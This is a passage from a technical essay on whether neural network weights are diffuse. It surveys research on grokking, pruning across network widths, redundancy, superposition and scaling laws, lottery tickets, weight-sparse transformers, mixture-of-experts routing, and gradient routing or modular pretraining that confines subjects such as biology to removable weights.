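This definition of grokking is looser than the original. A model can have a low loss on a passage it hasn't read yet, which is already a kind of generalisation, and the tests use different tasks from the training text. The researchers also focused on questions that the model consistently answered correctly by the end of training, so accuracy on those had to rise at some point.

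To see what changed inside the model, they recorded which experts (groups of neurons that the model can switch on separately) each input used in each layer. After the model had memorised a group of texts, the lists of experts for different texts became more similar, especially in the early layers, but less similar in the last layer. This similarity correlated with test scores at about 0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value. However, there were at most ten data points, and two quantities that both change steadily over training will correlate even if they are unrelated.

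More similar lists mean that more inputs share the same experts. If the model was replacing separate memories with common rules, it did so by using the same parts for more texts. That may make a model easier to explain, but it doesn't bring the model closer to keeping separate functions in separate places. The study didn't measure how many weights within an expert were involved.

Evidence about grammar comes from much smaller models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) follows models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights through early training on web text. The usual split between training and test examples doesn't carry over to this setting, so the study divides test sentences for five grammatical phenomena by the model's exposure to them in training. In all five, accuracy rose first on the sentences that served as training examples and later on the others.

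Even a model that reads a stream of new text can thus master familiar cases of a grammatical pattern before it extends the pattern to new ones. This partly answers famouswaffles's objection, since the task is now English grammar. The study compares the models' representations and attention patterns before and after the change. Settling the dispute about weights would also require removing weights at both stages and counting how many each grammatical rule depends on.

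## Whether larger models and longer training make weights less diffuse

noosphr blames diffuse weights on too little compute as well as too little data. Engineers can spend extra compute on a larger network or on longer training.

### Wider networks use more weights

Suppose a task requires 100,000 weights. If training uses only as many weights as the task requires, a network with 200,000 weights should depend on half of them, and a network with two million should depend on a twentieth.

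Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, tested this prediction on image classifiers. They trained the same design at several widths, then set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, 2% at a time, until accuracy on held-out images fell by 5%. They didn't retrain between steps, because they wanted to measure the solution that training had found, not the smallest network that could do the task. These are the results for a network with two hidden layers that reads handwritten digits:

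| Width (standard = 1) | Total weights | Share needed | Number needed | Share needed if the number stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24,000 | 71% | 17,000 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 126,000 | 51% | 64,000 | 91% |
| 1 | 266,000 | 43% | 115,000 | 43% |
| 2 | 592,000 | 39% | 231,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32% | 622,000 | 6% |

The widest network had 50 times as many units in each hidden layer as the narrowest. Over that range, the share of weights needed fell by more than half, but the number needed rose about 37-fold. Even after pruning, the widest network had more weights than the next widest had before pruning. The task didn't require so many weights, because a wide network can copy a narrow one and leave its other weights at zero.

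The researchers also trained networks whose widths varied 20-fold to recognise objects in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In a residual network, whose layers add their output to their input, the share stayed between 53% and 55%. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, it fell from 78% to 36% when they trained the network with Adam. The number of weights needed still rose steeply in both. Language models may behave similarly, since Schoots and colleagues report that earlier pruning results for OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights fit the same pattern.

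The method probably overstates how many weights matter. Some small weights are crucial and some large ones aren't, so removing weights by size is unlikely to find the smallest subset that works. The researchers also trained without weight decay, which in the grokking experiments removed what the learned rule didn't need.

### Three explanations for the extra weights

One possible explanation is that the starting weights determine what share of weights can be removed. If weights that start small also end small, and small weights don't matter, then about the same share should be removable at any width. Schoots and colleagues measured the overlap between the smallest 40% of weights before training and the smallest 40% afterwards. They put the overlap expected by chance at 16%, which is 40% of 40%. But that figure is a share of all weights, and by that measure the overlap can't exceed 40%, while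 some of the overlaps they report are close to 60%. The right baseline is therefore probably 25% or 40%, depending on how they measured overlap.

The broad result holds with any of these baselines. In the first two layers of the widest digit network, the overlap was only 3 to 5%, so the starting weights can't explain its density. In the convolutional layers of the networks trained with Adam, the overlap was 58 to 60%, so the starting weights may contribute there. Changing how the starting weights were chosen changed the share needed only slightly.

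Wider networks might also compute something different that takes more weights. To check this, the researchers compared which held-out images each network classified correctly. The widest digit networks resembled one another, while the narrowest differed a great deal. The convolutional networks showed no pattern related to width. The comparison is crude because two networks can get the same images right for different reasons.

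The remaining explanation, the most favourable to noosphr, is that a wider network might use its extra units to separate functions that a narrow one has to combine. It would then depend on more weights, but each would have fewer uses. Schoots and colleagues didn't measure this directly, but they cite a study of a network with one hidden layer. With Adam or Adagrad, a related optimiser, doubling the width from about 300 units made units more selective for a single digit. With plain gradient descent, the effect was mixed. A unit that responds mainly to the digit 7 may still combine several features of a 7, so selectivity is only a rough guide to how many functions a unit combines.

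A wider network may also use more weights simply because gradient descent can spread a function over more units, as with the copied neuron.

### Spare neurons in wide layers

A wide layer does contain a lot of redundant information. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Vedant Nanda (not the Nanda of the grokking experiments), Speicher and colleagues studied ResNet50, an image classifier whose last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons. The network had been trained on ImageNet-1k, a large set of labelled photographs. They chose 20% of these neurons at random and trained a linear classifier on their activations to sort the CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier trained on all the neurons, and different random choices gave nearly the same result.

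The neurons don't have to be copies of each other for this to work. Take three neurons that respond to "in French" ($f$) and "is a question" ($q$):

$$h_1 = f + q, \qquad h_2 = f - q, \qquad h_3 = 2f + q$$

A French question gives the activations 2, 0 and 3. We can recover $f$ from any two of the neurons, as $(h_1 + h_2)/2$, $h_3 - h_1$ or $(h_2 + h_3)/3$, all of which equal 1. Either neuron in the pair then gives $q$. Every neuron responds to both features, but the classifier can do without any one neuron because two numbers are enough to recover two features.

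Something like this seems to happen in ResNet50. Random subsets with more than about 20% of the layer's neurons did roughly as well as the same number of principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. So a random subset that large captures about as much of the variation as any set of that size can.

How many neurons are expendable depends on the task. The researchers could discard 90% of the neurons for CIFAR-10 and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, but they could discard only 50% for a version with 100 categories and 20% for a set of 102 kinds of flowers. Most of the lost accuracy came from a few categories, so a random subset of neurons may preserve the broad distinctions between images while losing some of the fine ones.

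Redundancy decreased when the researchers retrained ResNet50 with a narrower last layer. With eight neurons in the layer, they needed about 90% of it to come close to the full layer's accuracy. Neither dropout nor a penalty on neurons that vary together changed redundancy much. The researchers conjecture that redundancy is a natural consequence of a wide layer.

More pretraining data didn't remove the redundancy either. Two vision transformers (transformers that process images) were more redundant after training on ImageNet-21k than after training on the smaller ImageNet-1k, although the size of the difference varied between tasks. ImageNet-21k has many more categories as well as more images, so the comparison doesn't show which of these was responsible. Either way, redundancy increased, whereas noosphr's claim suggests it would decrease.

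However, these experiments tested what a new classifier could read from the activations. In the example, a later layer that computes $f$ as $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ would fail without $h_2$, even though $h_1$ and $h_3$ are enough to compute $f$. The results show that the layer's information is redundant, but the network's own weights may still depend on particular neurons.

### More room for more features

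Superposition, unlike redundancy, should end once a layer has a dimension for every feature. To study what happens as layers approach that size, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model of superposition with varying numbers of dimensions. The inputs had 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average.

In narrow layers, the network stored some features as directions of substantial length and dropped the rest, whose directions had nearly zero length. Wider layers stored more of the features, and at a critical width the layer stored them all. Beyond that width, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions.

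The layer stored more features than it had dimensions at every width shown. The number of features per dimension rose as the layer widened toward the critical width. It fell only beyond that width, when the layer already stored every feature.

The transition comes from a choice between two kinds of error. Dropping a feature causes an error that doesn't depend on the width, while storing it causes interference, which shrinks as the layer gets wider. For $n$ features, of which $E$ are active on average, the two errors are similar at a width of about

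$$m^* \sim E \,\ln\frac{n}{E}$$

up to a constant factor. This has the same form as the compressed-sensing limit given earlier. The critical width grows very slowly with the total number of features, whereas the width that would end superposition grows in direct proportion to it:

| Features | Active on average | $E \ln(n/E)$ | Width with one dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 265 | 10,000 |
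| 1,000,000 | 50 | 495 | 1,000,000 |

There is a vast range of widths in between at which a network stores every feature and the features still share dimensions.

Guo and colleagues also show why training doesn't stop at one feature per dimension. Once every dimension has a feature, adding another in the opposite direction to an existing one removes about 200 times as much error as it causes, because each feature in their experiment is active on only 0.5% of inputs. So in this model, sharing dimensions reduces error until the layer is large enough to give every feature its own.

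The theory assumes that features are independent and treats interference as random noise. If some features are more common than others, the rare ones are the last to get a direction and the critical width is larger. Guo and colleagues haven't tested the transition in a full language model.

### What scaling laws suggest about superposition

Language models' loss falls predictably as they get larger, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that shrinking interference is an important reason. They used a toy model like the one above, but changed the weight decay to control how many features it stored. The model dropped the rarer features under ordinary weight decay, but stored nearly all features under a reversed form that pulls every feature's direction towards length 1.

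They call the first outcome weak superposition. Here the loss comes mainly from the missing features, so it depends on how common those are. If the feature at rank $i$ has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha - 1}$, where $m$ is the model's width. For $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from overlaps between stored features. When many directions share $m$ dimensions as evenly as possible, the square of a typical overlap is about $1/m$, so doubling the width $m$ halves the loss. The result held for several frequency distributions, though the loss fell faster when $\alpha$ was above about 1.5.

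The researchers then compared four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The best fit was $a = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part that does depend on it. From the published scaling law for another family, Chinchilla, they derived a similar exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

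Token frequencies in text have an $\alpha$ close to 1. If tokens were the features and superposition were weak, the exponent should be close to 0, and widening a model would hardly help. The fitted value is much closer to 1, the value expected under strong superposition.

Liu and colleagues also examined the matrix that turns a language model's final activations into a score for each token. It often has more than 50,000 rows, one per token, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows must overlap. Their average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$ as the model's width $m$ grew.

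If this account is right, superposition does less harm in larger models but does not disappear. Consider a model with 4,096 dimensions and 50,000 tokens. Giving every token its own dimension would require making the model about 12 times as wide. In the Chinchilla family, the number of weights grows as the width to the power of 2.52, so at that rate the wider model would have about 550 times as many weights. It would also need dimensions for everything else it represents, such as facts and grammatical roles.

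Less interference doesn't make the weights more local either. If a connection between two features spreads over a whole matrix, making both layers four times as wide halves the typical overlap between features but spreads the connection over 16 times as many weights.

The evidence that superposition causes the scaling law is weaker than the close match suggests. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so finding this pattern in a trained matrix doesn't show that training arranged the rows to reduce interference. As Shi and colleagues point out, the measurements cover only this matrix and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

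Redundancy could also produce an exponent near 1. If $m$ units perform the same task with independent errors, averaging them divides the expected squared error by $m$. Liu and colleagues discuss a theory of this kind, but think it applies mainly to models with more capacity than their data require. The exponent alone doesn't show whether a model packs more features into each dimension or averages many noisy copies.

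The wider models in these families also have more layers, which further complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. They didn't study how the loss changes with more data or training steps, so their result covers only the part of noosphr's compute argument about model size.

### Larger models get deeper as well as wider

The best width for a transformer grows more slowly than its number of weights, because that number is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width, and extra depth also improves performance. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 shapes, with 300,000 to 50 million weights. The best depth rose from six layers at the smallest size to 40 at the largest. According to their fit, a model with ten times as many weights should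 be about 2.9 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide.

If that trend continued in large models, width would catch up with the number of features even more slowly. The fit covers only one training recipe and models far smaller than the ones people use, so it can't reliably predict exact shapes. But Liu and colleagues also observe that as models grew from 70 to 700 billion weights, developers seem to have added mainly depth.

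Sun and colleagues also measured what they call gradient superposition, which concerns how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. For each input, let $J$ be the matrix of these responses, with one row per output and one column per input coordinate. They calculate

$$G = \text{average of } J^{T}J, \qquad F = \|G\|$$

where $\|G\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $G$. Two small networks show what $F$ adds to a measure of total response. If one input controls one output and another input controls a second output, each with a slope of 1, then

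$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

If both inputs instead control the same output, again with slopes of 1, then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = 2$$

The squared slopes add up to 2 in both networks, but $F$ is higher when the responses overlap.

At 10 million weights and above, shapes with a lower loss also had a lower $F$ at the same budget, with correlations of at least 0.95. The correlations were slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million weights. The researchers suggest that well-chosen shapes amplify errors less, but they proved such a link only for a form of linear regression.

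$F$ falls when responses get weaker as well as when features become better separated, so a low $F$ doesn't show that features are well separated. It also doesn't count features or measure how many weights carry them. In Sun and colleagues' version of the experiment in which networks switch from storing examples to storing features, $F$ peaked at 500 training examples and then fell. But at 40,000 examples the network's loss was 0.9932, slightly worse than the 0.9924 from ignoring the input and always giving the average answer.

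### Longer training at a fixed size

An engineer can also use extra compute to train a model of the same size on more text. This might help the model replace memorised answers with rules, as in grokking. The extra text also gives the same number of weights more to store, which may use up spare capacity and make the weights harder to compress.

One way to test this is to round the weights after training so that each takes fewer bits. For example, rounding to the nearest quarter turns 0.4 into 0.5. If a model works equally well after rounding, it didn't depend on the exact values. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Tanishq Kumar, Zachary Ankner and colleagues found that rounding does more damage to models trained on more data. Beyond a certain point, extra training data made the rounded model worse, although the unrounded model kept improving. They fitted their predictions to more than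 465 training runs and checked them on models with up to 1.7 billion weights.

This suggests that longer training leaves less room for error in each weight. But needing precise weights is different from any of the four kinds of diffuseness. If a network detects French with a single weight that has to be 0.4, rounding that weight can break the detector, even though the function isn't spread out. But a function spread over a thousand weights may survive rounding because many of the errors cancel.

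A result about sparse models seems to conflict with this. In *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, Elias Frantar and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for text and images with different shares of their weights set to zero. They found that, for a fixed number of non-zero weights, the best share of zeros rises with the amount of training data, so sparse networks become more useful as training gets longer.

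The two results are compatible because they hold different things constant. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues took a network of a given size and disturbed it after training. The more the network has learned, the more there is to damage. Frantar and colleagues fixed the number of non-zero weights but let the total number of weights grow. With 100 million non-zero weights, an engineer can build a dense network of that size or one with 400 million weights, three-quarters of them zero. The larger network offers many more possible connections to choose from, and long training makes better use of that choice.

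More training can make a dense model harder to compress, while it makes a sparse model of the same effective size a better choice. Neither result shows that ordinary training makes weights sparse given enough data, because Frantar and colleagues imposed the zeros during training.

### Lottery tickets

Work on the lottery ticket hypothesis most clearly shows the difference between the weights a task needs and the weights that training uses. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the hypothesis in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a dense network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and trained the resulting sparse network. They often repeated this procedure to remove more weights.

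On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Frankle and Carbin found sparse networks with less than 10 to 20% of the original weights that matched the full network's accuracy closely in a similar number of training steps. When they gave the same connections new random starting values, the networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. They called the successful combination of connections and starting values a winning ticket. They hypothesized that a dense network trains well partly because it contains many possible tickets, and at least one is likely to have starting values that happen to train well.

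Schoots and colleagues needed 43% of the weights in their standard digit network, even though they accepted a 5% loss of accuracy. Lottery tickets need fewer, probably mainly because they are retrained. A ticket can learn a new solution that fits its few connections, while a network that isn't retrained has to keep the solution it already found, which uses many more.

The tickets show that these tasks don't require a dense network, but not that training one produces a sparse solution. Frankle and Carbin had to train the dense network to find out which connections to keep. A large network may therefore help find a function that a much smaller one could compute.

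Training may also end so often at a denser solution because there are more of them. A network with ten weights has 45 subsets of two weights but 252 subsets of five, so if solutions were spread evenly over subsets, most would use about half of the weights. As Schoots and colleagues describe, Ramanujan and colleagues searched an untrained convolutional network for subsets of its random weights that could classify CIFAR-10 images without being changed. The best subsets contained about half of the weights, and others that worked well contained between 30% and 70%.

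If the same arithmetic applies to trained networks, the number of weights they use should grow in proportion to their size, roughly as it did in the residual networks. But the search results include only the best subsets, so they don't show how common working subsets of each size are. The search also used a learned method, which may favour certain sizes.

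## Training networks to keep their weights sparse or separate, and what it costs

Lottery tickets show that ordinary training can use far more weights than a task needs. Engineers can prevent this by changing the training rule, either to force most weights to zero or to let selected data update only selected weights. Both approaches make language models' weights less diffuse, but they have very different drawbacks.

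### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. The models were similar in design to GPT-2 and usually had eight layers. After each Adam update, the researchers set all but the largest-magnitude weights in every matrix to zero.

A weight at zero can become non-zero again, because training still computes its gradient. Suppose the smallest non-zero weight in a matrix is 0.020. If the next update moves another weight from 0 to 0.021, that weight is kept and the 0.020 weight is set to zero. The network starts dense, and the number of non-zero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end.

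With so few connections, a neuron can read from only a few dimensions of the residual stream, so the network gains little by spreading a feature over many of them. Limiting connections also removes most of the accidental ones. In the earlier example with three features in a plane, the neuron that detected questions also received −0.5 from every French text, only because the two directions overlap. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles about how transformers work, calls such connections interference weights. They make a network hard to read even for someone who knows all its features, because they suggest relationships that the network doesn't use.

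### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it.

A circuit here consists of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, the search gives every node a switch and trains the switches by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. The training penalises both errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over ordinary code, so it can't carry information about the prompt.

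The search aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which a model reaches if it always gives the correct continuation a probability of about 86%. At any given target loss, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on code. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, the sparse model did very badly at the task. The rest of the model therefore had no adequate spare copy of the circuit, which suggests low redundancy as well as sparse connections.

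Part of the difference comes from how edges are counted. If 20 neurons read from 20 dimensions, a dense model has 400 edges between them, even if few of them matter. A sparse model in which each neuron has three incoming weights has at most 60. The researchers removed nodes rather than individual edges, so they didn't test how many of a dense circuit's edges could be removed.

### Closing a string

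The simplest circuit they describe closes a Python string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

In the first MLP layer, a detector neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark, and a type neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head combines the two signals. An attention head multiplies a number from the current token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key. It attends most to the token with the highest product and copies another number, the value, from that token. In this head, the detector neuron supplies the key and the type neuron the value, while the query is always about the same positive number.

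Suppose that the query times the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The head's attention to the opening mark is then

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 9e^0} = \frac{148.4}{157.4} = 0.94$$

If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94. A positive output makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative output makes it close with a single one.

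The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for a person to check every weight. This makes it nearly as readable as an expert system, a result noosphr expected only when the rules in the data are simple enough. The rule for closing a string is simple, but dense models trained on the same code needed much larger circuits for such tasks, so the readable weights came from how the model was trained.

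Even in this circuit, some parts have more than one use. The two neurons and the head's query-key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to unrelated things in ordinary code.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average to a threshold. Two open brackets in eight tokens give an average of 0.25, and one gives 0.125, so a threshold of 0.2 would separate them. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, which is below that threshold. The researchers predicted that long nested lists would cause errors, and they did, even in the full model. They also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may count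 brackets in a similar way with more diffuse weights.

### Circuits that pruning can create

A small circuit can do a task without being the mechanism that the full model uses. Suppose that three nodes contribute 3, −3 and 0.1 to an output, so the full model outputs 0.1. If the search for a circuit switches off the node that contributes −3, the output rises to 3.1. The circuit then shows a behaviour that the removed node cancels in the full model.

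Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found signs that these circuits may not reflect how the model works. The study used two-layer models trained on children's stories. In one task, the model had to follow a sentence about a boy or a girl with "he" or "she", and the circuit for this had about ten nodes. In a nonsense version, the right answers were "is" for boys and "when" for girls. The model had no reason to learn this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time.

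Other circuits behaved differently from the model they came from. In one, a node detected questions, but it didn't do so in the full model. On a task with two names, the full model predicted the right pronoun in 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender. Many of the circuits failed on these prompts because they predicted a pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. This shortcut had worked on all the prompts used in the search.

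Counting nodes instead of edges, Drori still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third task, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models showed none. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their average, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good approach. The bracket circuit is better evidence than the 16-fold average because its predictions held in the full model.

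### Reading one weight at a time

If a network's weights are not diffuse, it should be possible to describe what each one does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in sparse and dense models without choosing tasks in advance.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers kept the weight at zero except where the rule applied. Let $L$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_0$ the loss with the weight at zero everywhere, and $L_r$ the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. The rule's recovery is

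$$1 - \frac{L_r - L}{L_0 - L}$$

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010, and that restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0001. Restoring it there recovers 90% of the effect. The researchers also restored the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passed if restoring the weight where it applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it elsewhere recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens was needed because a rule that always applies would recover the whole effect without explaining it.

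They then tested the rules on new text. These are the shares of non-zero MLP weights with a rule that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

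The strict test requires a good average score and more consistency than chance would produce. The paper's abstract reports 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns.

The two models trained on children's stories give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. By the strict test, the sparse model had more than six times the dense model's share of readable weights. One neuron in the Python model responded to numbers and had nine non-zero incoming weights. Different weights mattered for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, so the weights revealed more detail about the neuron than its activations did.

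A weight in a dense model rarely has much effect on its own, so it is harder to find a rule for it. The low shares for dense models are therefore partly due to non-locality as well as multiple use. But the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, so weak effects don't explain the whole gap.

Most non-zero weights failed the strict test even in the best model. Some may have roles that these rules can't express, because the rules depend mainly on one token and its neighbours. A weight that matters only inside a long quotation would probably fail. The shares also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. We can also know when a weight matters without knowing what it computes.

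### The trade-off between ability and sparsity

Sparse weights make a model less capable. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, circuits got smaller but the loss on code rose. When they made the model wider and kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, the loss fell and circuits got smaller.

The wider model does better partly because the positions of the non-zero weights also carry information. Specifying one position takes about 27 bits if there are 100 million to choose from, and about 30 if there are a billion. With the same number of connections, a wider model can therefore be connected in more ways, and each neuron has fewer connections.

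Here, extra size makes weights less diffuse, as noosphr's claim would suggest, but this depends on the cap on non-zero weights. Without such a cap, Schoots and colleagues' wider image classifiers depended on more weights. Extra training text lowered the sparse models' loss on code but generally made their circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A follow-up post from the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the extra compute "a terrible cost". This extra compute is one reason Yan and colleagues split the matrices of existing dense models instead of training sparse ones.

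Some of this inefficiency comes from the current training method. For example, many neurons stop activating during training, which wastes the compute used on them. The researchers think better methods could recover some of it, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

They also found that concepts in harder tasks were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that a little superposition may be worthwhile even for a sparse model, or that a width of a few thousand units may be too small and concepts would no longer be spread out this way with millions.

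To learn about dense models at a lower cost, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. They changed the activation of a single node that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, and translated that change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark, so the node corresponded to a direction that the dense model uses. The researchers tried this on only two tasks, and it worked less well on the other one.

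### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in another way. A layer has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one. For each token, a small router scores every expert, and only the highest-scoring ones process the token. If a layer has 64 experts of a million weights each and each token goes to four of them, the layer uses only 4 million of its 64 million weights, about 6%, on any one token.

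This saves compute, but it doesn't make the weights sparse. Almost every weight inside an expert is non-zero, so Gao and colleagues class these models as dense. A feature can still spread over a whole expert, and unrelated features can share one.

The router also won't necessarily divide the work as a person would. Engineers often train it to use all experts about equally, so that none goes unused. But if two experts each process 25 French texts and 25 recipes, the load is balanced and neither has specialised.

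*Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) distinguishes balanced use from specialisation in this way, and proposes training the router to group inputs that would change an expert's weights in compatible directions. This improved accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned existing language models to classify English text, whether the router chose one expert or four. They haven't tried it when training a large model from scratch, which is when experts would first acquire their skills.

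Gao and colleagues suggest combining experts with sparse weights. They expect that if each token uses only some experts, a model could keep more non-zero weights without computing in superposition. A finding by Li, Fan and Zhou about OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, gives some reason for caution. In its early layers, different texts came to use more similar sets of experts as training went on.

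### Deciding where a network learns something

Engineers can also choose which part of a network learns what. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed using labels on the training data to determine which weights each example can change.

In the earlier example of two neurons that always detect French together, ordinary gradient descent takes their weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). If we block the gradient to the second weight on French texts, the first two steps give (0.2, 0) and (0.36, 0), and training ends at (1, 0). The data are the same and the network still uses both weights to compute its output, so the difference comes only from the updates.

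Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They used the digits 0 to 4 to train only one half of the 32 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to train only the other half, and they penalised the numbers' absolute values. A separate network given only the half for 5 to 9 could redraw those digits, but it produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. A network trained on only one group of digits can also redraw the other group well, so the two groups normally share features and don't split this way by default.

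The method can also gather a concept broader than its label. In a language model with 303 million weights, the researchers blocked gradients so that when the next token was "California", the only weights trained in layers 6 to 18 were those that write to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens closest to that dimension included Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which the researchers hadn't labelled. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California.

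They call this effect absorption. Once the chosen dimension helps to predict "California", it also helps a little with "Oregon". This reduces the error on "Oregon", so gradient descent is less likely to build the same feature elsewhere.

Separation was less clean in a model with 700 million weights. The researchers directed 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Switching those neurons off raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the rest of the model relied on them too. They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and retrained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge came back. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

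### A reserved place for biology

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reduced this dependence by also training the model with the reserved part switched off. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology. Training on biology articles changed only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model had to learn to work without them. They trained the whole model on the remaining articles in the usual way.

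At any given level of performance on general topics, the model with its reserved weights switched off did worse on biology than models that had never trained on biology articles. To check whether the knowledge was gone or just suppressed, the researchers retrained the model on biology. It needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model, as did a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. A model whose knowledge of biology the researchers had suppressed after training took only 50 steps.

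The overhead of the whole procedure was equivalent to 5 to 6% of the training compute. So for a broad subject, a small change to the training rule can largely overcome non-locality with modest overhead. Unlike the group penalty on parity networks, which left a network with only one of its two skills, this method keeps both until someone switches one off.

The labels don't have to be complete. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, so those 144 million tokens could change any weight. After they removed the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights, and leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

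*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a small MLP for each subject beside the main MLP in every layer. In a model with 800 million weights, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on text about a subject always updated that subject's module, but updated the shared weights only half the time. Updating the shared weights more often makes the model better at the subject, but leaves more of the knowledge outside the module.

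Each score below is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a small model trained on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on topics whose module was on. Separate models, each trained without some of the topics, scored 0.96 on both. With one topic's module off, GRAM scored 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen it. The last two scores are well above zero because stories on different topics share most of their language, which a model learns from the other stories.

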